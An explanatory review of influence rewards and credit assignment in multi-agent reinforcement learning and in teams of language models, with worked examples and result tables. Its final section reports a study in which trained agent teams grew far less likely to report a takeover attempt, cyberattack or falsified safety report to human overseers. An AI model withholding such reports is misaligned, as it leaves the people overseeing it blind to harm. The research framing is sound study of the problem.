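This measure, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if j would have acted the same way whatever k did. Agent k's bonus is the sum of these divergences over all the agents it can influence, and k trains on a weighted sum of this bonus and its ordinary reward.

For example, let robot B in the two-door game see A's door before choosing its own. A tosses a fair coin, and B copies A 90% of the time. When A goes right, B goes right with probability 0.9. If A had gone left, that probability would have been 0.1, so the average is 0.5. With logarithms to base 2, A's influence is

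0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 bits.

By symmetry, A also earns 0.53 for going left.

Averaged over k's actions, the influence reward equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which measures how much you learn about j's action by seeing k's. Mutual information can't exceed the variety in k's behaviour. If A always goes right, the average in step 3 is the same as the probabilities in step 1, and A earns no bonus even if B would copy it perfectly. An agent also earns more for unusual actions. If B always copies A and A goes right only 10% of the time, A gets 3.3 bits for going right and 0.15 for going left.

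### Results in two social dilemmas

Jaques and colleagues tested the influence reward with five agents in Cleanup, the game with an orchard and a dirty river, and in Harvest, where apples grow back more slowly when fewer are left nearby. In both games, an agent can gain in the short run at the group's expense. Each agent received its own ordinary reward, mainly 1 for each apple it picked.

The experiments tested three versions of the influence reward. The basic version calculates influence directly from the other agents' policies. The second rewards an agent for messages that change what listeners do. In the third, each agent learns to predict the others' actions and estimates its own influence from those predictions. The table gives the total reward of all five agents at the end of training. Inequity aversion is an earlier method that penalises agents for earning much more or less than the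 others.

| Method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Individual reward only | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, basic | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence from predictions | 392 | 588 |

Every version beat agents with only individual rewards, but none beat inequity aversion in both games. The scores come from the best settings found in a search, with five runs each. In Harvest, the researchers excluded runs in which one agent never learned to pick apples, because a passive agent leaves more for the others and inflates the total.

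One Cleanup run shows how influence can help. An agent with the influence reward learned to move only when it was going after an apple. When it moved, a nearby agent could therefore infer that there was an apple outside the nearby agent's view. The other agents had no influence reward and wandered while they waited, so their movements didn't carry this information.

These results don't show that influence rewards help a team that already shares a reward. In Cleanup and Harvest, the ordinary rewards give agents a reason to exploit one another, and the influence bonus may have helped by weakening that conflict. Jaques and colleagues also trained agents that valued the others' rewards at 85% of their own, and these agents earned a higher total reward without an influence bonus.

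### Influence has a size but no sign

The social influence reward measures how much a teammate's behaviour changes, but not whether the change helps the team. The table uses the two-door game again, with B moving second, and A tosses a fair coin in each row.

| B's response to A's door | A's influence bonus | Average team reward |
|---|---|---|
| Copies A 90% of the time | 0.53 | 9 |
| Takes the other door 90% of the time | 0.53 | 1 |
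| Ignores A | 0 | 5 |

A robot that blocks a narrow corridor can likewise change its teammate's route as much as one that steps aside.

Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might influence another uncooperatively. They built a small test in which one agent was trapped in a box and another could either let it out or eat apples. Agents without the influence bonus never opened the box, while agents with it opened the box in 88% of episodes. But the free agent had no comparable way to gain influence by doing harm, so the test couldn't show which kind of influence agents would choose when both are available.

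The version with messages gives the listener some protection, because its choice of actions is trained only on its ordinary reward and it can learn to ignore messages that don't help it. Across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds per game, agents that were influenced more tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. This protection should work better under a shared reward, because whatever helps the listener then also helps the team. It doesn't extend to physical interference, since a robot can't ignore a teammate standing in its way.

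The bonus can also change which joint policy is best, even if every teammate tries to help. Suppose B misreads A's door 1% of the time. If both robots always go right, they earn 10 and A gets no influence bonus. If A tosses a coin and B copies what it sees, they earn 9.9 on average, and A's influence is 0.92 bits. When the weight on influence is above about 0.11, the coin-tossing policy has the higher total, even though always going right never fails. By contrast, steering A to the right before B has settled can determine the whole team's outcome while A's influence bonus falls to zero.

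### Adding influence to a team reward

Du, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to agents that share a reward. In their method, SCIC, agent i receives

r + α Σⱼ I(Sⱼ′ ; Aᵢ | sᵢ),

where r is the team reward, α is a weight, and I is the mutual information between agent i's action and teammate j's next state, given agent i's current state. When estimating this, SCIC draws agent i's actions evenly from all those available instead of from its policy. An agent therefore doesn't have to vary its behaviour to earn the bonus.

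This makes the bonus depend on where the agent is, not on what it does there. A robot next to a teammate earns the same bonus whether it pushes the teammate or makes way for it, so in a single decision the bonus can't make harming a teammate more attractive than helping it. Over a longer task, the bonus draws agents towards places where they can affect one another. This is useful if the team has to surround a target, but not if the robots would do better in separate rooms. Suppose two robots earn the team 1 per step by working apart. Crowding together earns the team nothing but gives each robot 1 bit of influence over the other. An α above 1 would make each robot prefer crowding together.

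Du and colleagues used much smaller weights. They tried five values from 0 to 0.5 in a predator–prey task, and 0.01 worked best. They compared SCIC with MADDPG, a centralised training method in which each agent has its own critic that takes every agent's actions as input. SCIC achieved higher rewards in predator–prey, landmark and line-formation tasks, though the difference was small with four predators. They don't prove that SCIC preserves the best joint policy. Its bonus rewards influence whether it helps or hurts the team, so the main safeguard is a small weight.

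LAIES, the 2023 method for combating lazy agents, rewards agents for affecting external states, such as those of enemy units, rather than teammates. An agent that does nothing earns little of this bonus, but an effect on the enemy can help or hurt the team. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Byeon and colleagues, 2026) reports results from SMAX's StarCraft battles with varying enemy strategies. LAIES won 54% of battles against strategies it had trained on and 22% against new ones, while MAPPO, which has no influence bonus, won 61% and 35%. This is a harsh test because LAIES was not designed for changing opponents, but it shows that such a bonus can leave a team worse off.

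PMIC (2022) uses the team's returns to determine which kinds of dependence to encourage. It measures the mutual information between the state of the environment and the agents' joint action, then increases it for behaviour seen in high-return episodes and reduces it for behaviour seen in low-return ones. This separates helpful from harmful dependence only roughly, because it relies on the return of the whole episode. If A blocks B early on and the team recovers and wins, the blocking still counts as high-return behaviour. Returns also count as high relative to what the team has achieved so far, so PMIC may reinforce a mediocre joint policy until the agents happen to find a better one.

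### Scaling influence by how well the team is doing

*MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates individual steps instead of whole episodes and includes effects several steps ahead. For example, an agent that moves out of a teammate's way may not change the teammate's next position, but may let it reach the prey three steps later. MAGIC estimates such delayed effects with a learned model of the environment.

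For each recorded step, the algorithm keeps the state and the teammates' actions fixed and replaces agent i's action with K alternatives (64 in the main experiments). The model predicts what would happen over the next H steps, usually three, in the actual case and in each alternative. After the replaced action, all agents follow their current policies. The size of agent i's effect is

cᵢ = Σₕ wₕ × average over teammates j and alternatives k of ‖zⱼ,ₕ − zⱼ,ₕ⁽ᵏ⁾‖.

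Here zⱼ,ₕ describes teammate j (its position and health, for example) h steps after the actual action, zⱼ,ₕ⁽ᵏ⁾ describes the same teammate h steps after alternative k, and the weights wₕ add up to 1. The algorithm then rescales cᵢ and caps it at 5.

This effect still has no sign, so MAGIC multiplies it by a number called a gate. The gate depends on whether the step went better than expected for the team:

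A = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

V is an estimate of the team's future return, trained on the task reward alone, and s′ is the next state. A is positive if the reward and the new state together are better than V predicted. After normalising A, the algorithm converts it into a gate κ between 0 and 1 using an S-shaped function, and agent i trains on

r + λκcᵢ,

where λ is 0.05.

The gate reduces the bonus for harmful influence but never makes it negative. In the good step, where the normalised A is 1, the gate is 0.73, so an agent with an effect of 1 gets 0.05 × 0.73 × 1 = 0.037. In the bad step, where the normalised A is −1, the gate is 0.27, so an agent with an effect of 4 gets 0.05 × 0.27 × 4 = 0.054. Badly disrupting a teammate can therefore earn a larger bonus than helping it slightly. The disruptive agent also shares the lower team reward, which may outweigh the difference in bonus.

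All agents also share the same gate at each step, so an agent that hindered the team can benefit from its teammates' good work. Yu and colleagues tried a separate gate for each agent, based on how its action compared with its alternatives. The separate gates did no better, perhaps because estimates for individual agents are noisier.

The experiments compared MAGIC with the earlier methods in three tasks with simple moving particles and six StarCraft battles, with five runs of each. The row without a bonus shows the algorithms MAGIC was added to, which were MADDPG in the particle tasks and MAPPO in StarCraft.

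| Method | Predator–prey return | Landmark return | Average StarCraft win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No influence bonus | 34.1 | −24.5 | 73.3% |
| Social influence | 42.9 | −23.9 | Not tested |
| PMIC | 44.6 | −25.2 | 69.4% |
| SCIC | 45.4 | −22.8 | 78.1% |
| MAGIC | 57.6 | −18.8 | 86.0% |

Yu and colleagues report average improvements over SCIC of 26.9% in the particle tasks and 10.1%, or 7.9 percentage points, in StarCraft. The particle figure is harder to interpret because two of the three tasks have negative scores, so the percentage change depends on where the scale's zero is. In the third task, for example, a rise from −1.1 to −0.7 counts as a 36.4% improvement. The gains in predator–prey and StarCraft are still substantial.

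Removing parts of MAGIC shows how much each one contributes. The StarCraft column is the average for three of the battles.

| Version | Predator–prey return | StarCraft win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No influence bonus | 34.1 | 75.6% |
| One step ahead, with gate | 41.8 | 82.5% |
| Three steps ahead, no gate | 47.3 | 84.4% |
| Three steps ahead, with gate | 57.6 | 88.8% |

Agents without the gate still did clearly better than agents with no bonus, so influence in these tasks was more often useful than harmful, even though the bonus did not require it to be. The gate accounted for just under half of the total gain in predator–prey and a third in StarCraft.

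The gate mattered more when the effects were hard to predict. Yu and colleagues added heavy random noise to the movements in predator–prey, so the model could barely distinguish large effects from small ones. The ungated bonus then reduced the return from 21.4 to 14.2, while full MAGIC scored 22.8, about the same as no bonus. Looking ten steps ahead instead of three also hurt performance, lowering the average win rate in the three battles to 68.2%, below that of agents with no bonus.

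MAGIC comes with a condition for preserving the team's best joint policy, which is another form of the tie-breaker condition. If the best policy beats every other policy by more than Δ, it remains the best when

N λ c_max / (1 − γ) < Δ,

where N is the number of agents and c_max is the cap on the effect. With five agents, λ = 0.05, a cap of 5 and γ = 0.95, the left-hand side is 25. That is more than the whole difference in predator–prey return between MAGIC and no bonus. In tasks with continuous movement, moreover, a slightly different policy usually earns a slightly different return, so no positive Δ exists. The condition is correct but doesn't cover these experiments, and the case for MAGIC rests on its measured results.

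### Weighting influence by what it is worth

Two methods from November 2026 try to measure the value of influence more directly. Teng, Li and Huang (2026), in *CARGO*, designed theirs for automated cars merging onto a motorway among human drivers. CARGO gives agent k a bonus for each teammate j that it influences:

log [ p(aⱼ | aₖ) / p̄(aⱼ) ] × Uⱼ.

The logarithm is positive if k's action made j's next action more likely and negative if k's action made it less likely. The term p̄ weights k's possible actions equally. Uⱼ is COMA's advantage applied to the teammate, so it is positive if j's action is better for the team than j's average. The bonus is therefore positive if k encourages a good action or discourages a bad one. CARGO also scales the bonus by a measure of confidence that the influence is real.

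This solves the problem in the two-door game. A's bonus averages about +2 if B copies A 90% of the time, and about −2 if B takes the other door 90% of the time. The social influence reward was 0.53 in both cases.

However, an agent can gain by creating a problem that its teammate has to solve. Suppose car A can either stay in its lane or cut in front of car B. If A stays in its lane, the team earns 10 whatever B does. When A cuts in, the team earns 9.5 if B brakes and 0 if it doesn't. B brakes 90% of the time when A cuts in and 10% of the time when A stays in its lane.

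| A's action | Average team reward | A's average bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in its lane | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Cuts in | 8.55 | 1.88 | 10.43 |

If A stays in its lane, B's action makes no difference, so A can't earn a bonus by influencing it. If A cuts in, braking becomes valuable, and A gets credit for making B more likely to brake. With the bonus weight of 1 that Teng and colleagues used, the total reward is higher when A cuts in, so CARGO's bonus doesn't always preserve the team's best policy. The incentive disappears if B learns to brake every time, because braking is then no better than B's average and Uⱼ is zero.

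In dense traffic, every car on the ramp merged without a collision in 31.0% of episodes with CARGO, compared with 18.7% for the best alternative. CARGO's crash rate was also 56% lower than that of the best alternative on that measure. The methods it beat included SCIC. But these figures are for the whole system, which, besides rewarding influence, predicts rare, severe risks and corrects policy updates that look unsafe. CARGO's theoretical guarantee for the task return applies to the safety corrections and assumes that the preceding policy update has already improved that return, so it doesn't guarantee that the influence bonus helps.

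The other method, LEICA, comes from Kim and colleagues' study of changing opponents and concerns influence on opponents or the environment rather than on teammates. LEICA divides the state into features that the team's actions change directly, such as its own units' positions, and features that mostly change in response, such as the enemy's movements. It weights each directly changed feature using estimates of how strongly that feature affects the later response and the team's expected return. An agent earns a bonus for changing the heavily weighted features more than its policy would on average.

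Both estimates use absolute values. If moving forward raises the team's expected return by 2 and moving back lowers it by 2, position gets the same weight in both cases, and the agent can earn the same bonus for moving in either direction. LEICA thus identifies what is worth changing, but the agent must learn from the team reward which way to change it. The comparison with the agent's own average limits this distortion by making the bonus average zero in any given state under the agent's current policy. The agent therefore can't accumulate the bonus simply by seeking out particular states, as it can with SCIC.

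LEICA performed well despite the missing sign. Over five kinds of battle with eight runs each, it won 78% of the time against familiar enemy strategies and 60% against new ones, compared with 61% and 35% for MAPPO. In a test with ten training configurations, removing the bonus but keeping the rest of the method cut the win rate against new strategies from 57% to 28%. Weights based only on influence gave 40%, and weights based only on the team's expected return gave 37%, so combining the two helped. Kim and colleagues don't prove that LEICA preserves the team's best policy, and LEICA has no term that would cancel the bonus over an episode.

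### Keeping the bonus from changing the goal

Designers could fade out the influence bonus, as with other temporary bonuses, to try to get its early benefits without changing what the team finally optimises. Jaques and colleagues instead gradually increased the weight on influence during training, while SCIC, MAGIC and CARGO use a fixed weight.

Alternatively, they could convert the bonus with Forbes and colleagues' method, PBIM. In the driving example, A would still receive its bonus after cutting in, but would lose the same amount at the end of the episode, so staying in its lane would again have the higher total. The conversion could also remove some of the benefit, because the bonus would cancel out for learners that use the whole episode's return. Comparing MAGIC with and without the conversion would show how much of its improvement depends on letting agents keep the bonus.

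## Does one shared reward work for teams of language models?

Researchers now also train teams of large language models. Typically, a lead agent divides up a task, and other agents search the web, write code or check results and then report back. The reward usually depends only on the final result, although a run can involve far more decisions than a StarCraft battle. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) reports that runs of one such team reach 1,500 coordinated steps, and that equal credit gives a pivotal message the same weight as a routine one.

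### One model in every role

In many of these teams, all the agents use the same model weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They behave differently only because they have different instructions and see different messages. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) compare the weights to a gene pool, because behaviour that succeeds in one role changes the model that plays every role.

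A bonus for one agent therefore no longer trains that agent alone. Suppose one model controls both robots in the two-door game with identical instructions for each, so each goes right with probability p. The average team reward is 10[p² + (1 − p)²], and its slope in p is 40p − 20. If robot A gets a bonus w for going right, the slope becomes 40p − 20 + w. Giving each robot a bonus of w/2 has the same effect.

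Once the robots have settled on the left, it also takes a larger bonus to move them if they share one policy. With separate policies, A starts to shift right when w exceeds 10. With one policy, w must exceed 20, because any shift right makes both robots more likely to leave the left door, and either could cause a mismatch.

If the instructions differ between roles, the model can learn to act differently in each one, and a bonus for the lead agent may mostly change how the model leads. But the bonus could also change how the model acts in other roles. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their targeted agent its own network.

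### The same credit for every agent

Avalon-M1 takes the shared reward furthest. A lead agent, called the CEO, can hire up to eight specialists, and they work together through a shared workspace and a message board. Zarov and colleagues trained the team's model, which has 120 billion parameters, in 147 environments that include mathematical proofs, software projects and financial trading. For most environments, they calculated credit as follows:

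1. The team attempts the same task 16 times.
2. For each attempt, the algorithm adds up the rewards from all the agents' actions.
3. It compares each total with the group's average. The standard formula subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation.
4. The result is the advantage for every token (a word or part of a word) that any agent wrote in that attempt.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so every token in a successful attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and every token in a failed one gets −0.58. A specialist whose work the CEO threw away gets the same advantage as the specialist that solved the problem in the same attempt.

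The method averages out this noise by using large amounts of data. Each update used 200 groups of attempts (3,200 attempts) at first and up to 900 groups (14,400 attempts) later. Zarov and colleagues also limited each attempt to two hours at first and just over five by the end, which made it worthwhile for agents to work in parallel. They added a penalty for hiring fewer specialists than allowed, so the experiment doesn't show that agents would form teams purely because teams earn more reward.

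The average score on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% before reinforcement learning to 51.8% after 200 training steps. This average covers four team sizes, including a single agent working alone, so some of the rise may come from a more capable model rather than better teamwork.

The table compares ways of using the trained model on five of the benchmarks. In the column for longer thinking, a single agent had to keep working until it had written as many tokens as the team. In the last column, eight agents worked without communicating, and the same model then picked one of their answers.

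| Benchmark | Single agent | CEO with up to eight specialists | Single agent, longer thinking | Eight separate attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad proofs | 23.8% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| Professional tasks (JobBench) | 21.4% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| Research reports (DRACO) | 50.5% | 57.4% | 56.0% | 50.4% |
| Hard web searches (BrowseComp) | 19.3% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 35.8% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 48.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 49.4% |

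Across all 16 benchmarks, the team scored 3.6 points higher than the single agent on average and did better on 12. On those 12, a single agent recovered about four fifths of the gain by thinking longer. Most of the improvement therefore came from using more computation. The clearer benefit was speed, since the team reached similar scores in about a third of the time.

Training seems to have taught the model to work in a team. Two other models each did worse on 12 of the 16 benchmarks with the same team set-up than alone, although Zarov and colleagues note that this may simply be because the set-up was unfamiliar to them.

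Zarov and colleagues report no version of Avalon-M1 with individual credit, and they didn't train a comparable model as a single agent only. Their results show that identical credit can be enough to train a useful team but not that it works as well as individual credit. They present the method as a baseline for such comparisons and say it is unclear whether it would scale on its own to teams of hundreds.

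### Training only the coordinator

Moonshot AI trained only one agent in Kimi K2.5 to avoid unstable training and ambiguity about how to divide credit among agents. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes this agent as a coordinator that creates subagents and gives them tasks. The subagents run on fixed, earlier versions of the model, and the coordinator receives their reports as information from its environment.

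Freezing the subagents removes both problems, because a learner whose teammates have fixed policies faces an ordinary single-agent task. The coordinator still has to learn when delegating is useful, and early in training it may default to doing everything itself. The developers therefore added a bonus for creating subagents. On its own, this bonus encouraged the coordinator to create subagents with no meaningful work, so the developers added a second bonus for subtasks that the subagents finish. Both bonuses shrink to zero during training, leaving only the task reward.

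On broad web searches, the team scored 79.0% on a measure that combines accuracy and completeness, while a single agent scored 72.8%. The team was also up to 4.5 times as fast. These results support using a team, but they don't show whether freezing the subagents was better than training all the agents together.

Freezing the subagents also prevents them from learning to produce the reports that the coordinator needs. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, point out another problem when one model plays both roles. If the finished system uses the newly trained weights for every agent, the coordinator has to work with subagents that differ from the ones it trained with.

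### Removing one worker at a time

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) keeps the shared reward and adds an estimate of each agent's contribution. Its method, SHARP, trains a planner that assigns subtasks to workers. The planner and workers all use the same 8-billion-parameter model. To calculate a worker's credit, the algorithm hides that worker's output, has the planner answer without it, and subtracts the new score from the original. The planner's credit depends on the average positive credit of its workers.

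Each agent's reward is 0.9 times the team's score (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), plus 0.9 times its own credit, plus a small reward for using tools correctly. Before the tool reward, a worker that supplies a fact the team would have failed without gets 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, and a worker that made no difference to a correct answer gets 0.9.

The method removes workers only from the full team, so its credit is a difference reward rather than the Shapley value it is named after. If two workers find the same essential fact, each gets a credit of 0.

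The credit can also be wrong when the score it is based on is wrong. One question in the experiments was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. A worker correctly reported that formal parties didn't exist yet, and the planner repeated this. When the algorithm hid the report, the planner answered "Democratic-Republican", which the benchmark counted as correct. The worker therefore received negative credit for an accurate report.

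SHARP did better than MATPO, a similar method that gives every agent only the shared reward.

| Benchmark | Shared reward only (MATPO) | With individual credit (SHARP) |
|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 47.00 | 50.76 |
| GAIA, text questions | 31.65 | 33.70 |
| WebWalkerQA | 7.47 | 8.50 |
| FRAMES | 37.10 | 37.29 |
| Average | 30.81 | 32.56 |

SHARP was ahead on all four benchmarks, but mostly by small margins. The largest gain, on MuSiQue, amounts to seven or eight of the 200 test questions, and each score there has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The MuSiQue score rose to 47.60 when only the planner was given credit and to 48.00 when only the workers were.

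Calculating the credit nearly doubled the training time per batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds. With the same total training time, the shared reward might have closed part of the gap. In an analysis of the trained team, about 13% of workers had positive credit, 4% had negative credit, and the rest had zero. Workers with zero credit got most of their feedback from the shared reward.

### Credit for agents that act in turn

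*COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) estimates each agent's credit without hiding any agent's work or scoring extra answers. The method is for teams whose agents act in a fixed order, such as a planner, a programmer and a reviewer. It first fits a simple model that predicts the team reward from the agents' actions. In the basic version, the prediction is a sum with one term per agent.

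To find an agent's credit, the algorithm holds everything before the agent's action fixed and samples how later agents would respond to that action. It repeats this for other actions the agent might have taken. The credit is the difference in average predicted reward between the actual action and the alternatives. It therefore includes the agent's influence on later agents only to the extent that this influence changes the predicted team reward.

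Deshmukh and colleagues first compared this with equal credit in simple games where each agent had four actions. The table gives the average normalised shortfall from the best reward during training, so lower is better.

| Number of agents | Equal credit | COSAC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.116 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.116 | 0.115 |
| 6 | 0.119 | 0.107 |
| 8 | 0.119 | 0.103 |
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.102 |

Equal credit worked better with two agents, but COSAC worked better with six or more, and its advantage grew with team size. One would expect this if noise from teammates is the main obstacle.

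Individual credit can work worse than equal credit if it rests on a poor model of how the agents' actions combine. In another game, two agents act in turn and earn a reward only if their choices match in a certain way, much as in the two-door game. COSAC models the reward as a sum of separate terms, which can't represent this kind of reward, and its shortfall was 0.144, compared with 0.104 for equal credit. When Deshmukh and colleagues added a term for each pair of actions, the shortfall fell to 0.084.

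They then tested the method, COSAC, on language models. Four small models answered ten science questions in turn, and each could see the earlier answers. When the reward depended on the agents agreeing on the correct answer, the average reward over training was 0.721 with COSAC and 0.663 with equal credit. When the reward depended on how many agents were individually correct, the averages were closer, at 0.757 with COSAC and 0.738 with equal credit, but equal credit had a slightly higher reward at the end of training.

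In a coding test, a planner, a programmer, a reviewer and a finaliser worked on ten short tasks. Each agent had its own trainable weights, so individual credit could train each agent separately. COSAC reduced the average shortfall during training by 61%, but a single task accounted for 81% of the gain in average reward, and the difference was borderline significant (p = 0.051). COSAC did better on four tasks, worse on four and equally well on two. In 22 of the 30 paired runs, both methods reached the same final reward, so the main benefit was faster learning on a few tasks.

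### All three approaches in one experiment

Wu and colleagues provide the most direct comparison. They started with a web-research team that had learned from examples and trained it further in three ways. In the first, only the lead agent learned. In the second, every agent received the same advantage.

In the third, another language model labelled each subagent's report helpful, neutral or harmful. This model's input included the correct answer and the evidence the subagent had found, but not the team's final answer. Subagents with helpful reports received the team's advantage only when it was positive, and those with harmful reports only when it was negative. Subagents with neutral reports received it either way.

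The results are for the BrowseComp benchmark. The last column shows the number of steps on the longest path through the run, assuming that subagents work in parallel.

| Training | Correct answers | Helpful reports | Harmful reports | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 72.5% | 27.1% | 12.9% | 403 |
| Lead agent only | 70.4% | 27.4% | 11.2% | 422 |
| Everyone, equal credit | 71.0% | 21.2% | 13.8% | 323 |
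| Everyone, credit adjusted by report | 73.5% | 31.5% | 9.9% | 244 |

Only the version with adjusted credit improved on the starting point, and it also needed the fewest steps. But with BrowseComp's 1,266 questions, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the differences between the three forms of training could partly be due to chance. Equal credit may also have done worse because it had only four attempts per question, compared with 16 for Avalon-M1.

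Besides removing misplaced credit, the adjustment in effect rewards subagents for reports that the judge considers helpful, even if those reports don't change the result. Suppose the team succeeds half the time whatever a subagent reports, and the advantage is +1 for success and −1 for failure. A report judged helpful then has an average advantage of +0.5, and one judged harmful has an average of −0.5. This is probably useful when the judge is right, but it means that the subagents no longer learn only from the final answer.

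### Agents that leave the work to others

Lazy agents also appear in teams of language models. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied ReMA, a system in which one agent plans how to solve a maths problem and another carries out the reasoning. The agents take turns, share one set of weights and receive the same advantage for every turn. After training, the reasoning agent often wrote nothing or just summarised the planner's message, so the planner did nearly all the work.

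Zhang and colleagues measured this by blocking the model from using one agent's message and checking how much its predictions for the next message changed. Both agents' messages had a substantial effect before training, but the reasoning agent's effect dropped sharply during training. The score on a set of 500 maths problems also fell from 75.0% to 74.4%, but that is a difference of only three problems, so the change in the agent's influence is much stronger evidence than the change in score. Instructing the agents not to give trivial responses reduced the imbalance but didn't remove it, and the score rose to 75.6%.

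Sharing weights therefore doesn't solve the lazy-agent problem, even though it helped VDN's agents in Fetch. One model can still learn to be active when given the planner's instructions and passive when given the other agent's.

Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training formula, which divides each run's credit by its number of turns. With an advantage of 1, each turn gets 1/2 in a two-turn run but 1/8 in an eight-turn run. Successful runs in which one agent contributes little tend to be short, so they get more reinforcement per turn. Short failures get a larger penalty per turn, so the formula discourages them, although the paper argues that it favours short runs even when they fail. Removing the division helped but didn't solve the problem, so Zhang and colleagues also gave credit for messages that affect what comes next. However, a message can have a large effect without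 being helpful.

Avalon-M1's specialists seem to have become more active, even though they also received identical credit. The share of team runs in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to about 60%, and the share in which an agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%. The time limit may explain some of the difference. When agents take turns, the planner can do all the work without delaying the team, but when they work in parallel against a deadline, an idle specialist reduces the team's reward.

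### Fewer reports to humans

A shared reward covers only what the designer chose to measure. Zarov and colleagues took versions of Avalon-M1 from different points in training and ran each version 30 times in each of three simulated scenarios, where the agents could behave harmfully or report a problem to a human authority.

The agents almost always refused to do harm. None of 2,400 agents took control from a human committee, and none joined a cyberattack when other agents urged them to. At least 99% of those asked to sign a falsified safety report refused. But they became less likely to tell anyone outside the team.

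| Scenario | Reported at step 50 | During later training | Reported at step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control from humans | 100% of runs | At most 7% from step 100 | At most 7% |
| Cyberattack | 77% of runs | 0–3% from step 150 | 0% |
| Falsified safety report | 68% of agents | Fell to 36%, then returned to 68% | 53% |

The decline lasted in the first two scenarios. In the third, reporting partly recovered, and the overall change was not statistically significant. The agents usually still recognised the problem. In the cyberattack scenario, for example, at least one agent considered alerting the human evaluators in nearly every run until step 180, although this fell to 70% of runs by step 200.

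Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, but their experiments don't isolate the cause. A single agent trained only on task results wouldn't receive a reward for reporting either, so sharing the reward may not have caused the decline. Training a single agent in the same environments and giving it the same tests would help show whether sharing the reward contributed.

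Reporting problems would be a secondary outcome in Liu and colleagues' terms, and Zarov and colleagues plan to try rewarding it. When agents share weights, a bonus for one specialist could make the whole team more likely to report problems, but too large a bonus could also teach every agent to raise false alarms.
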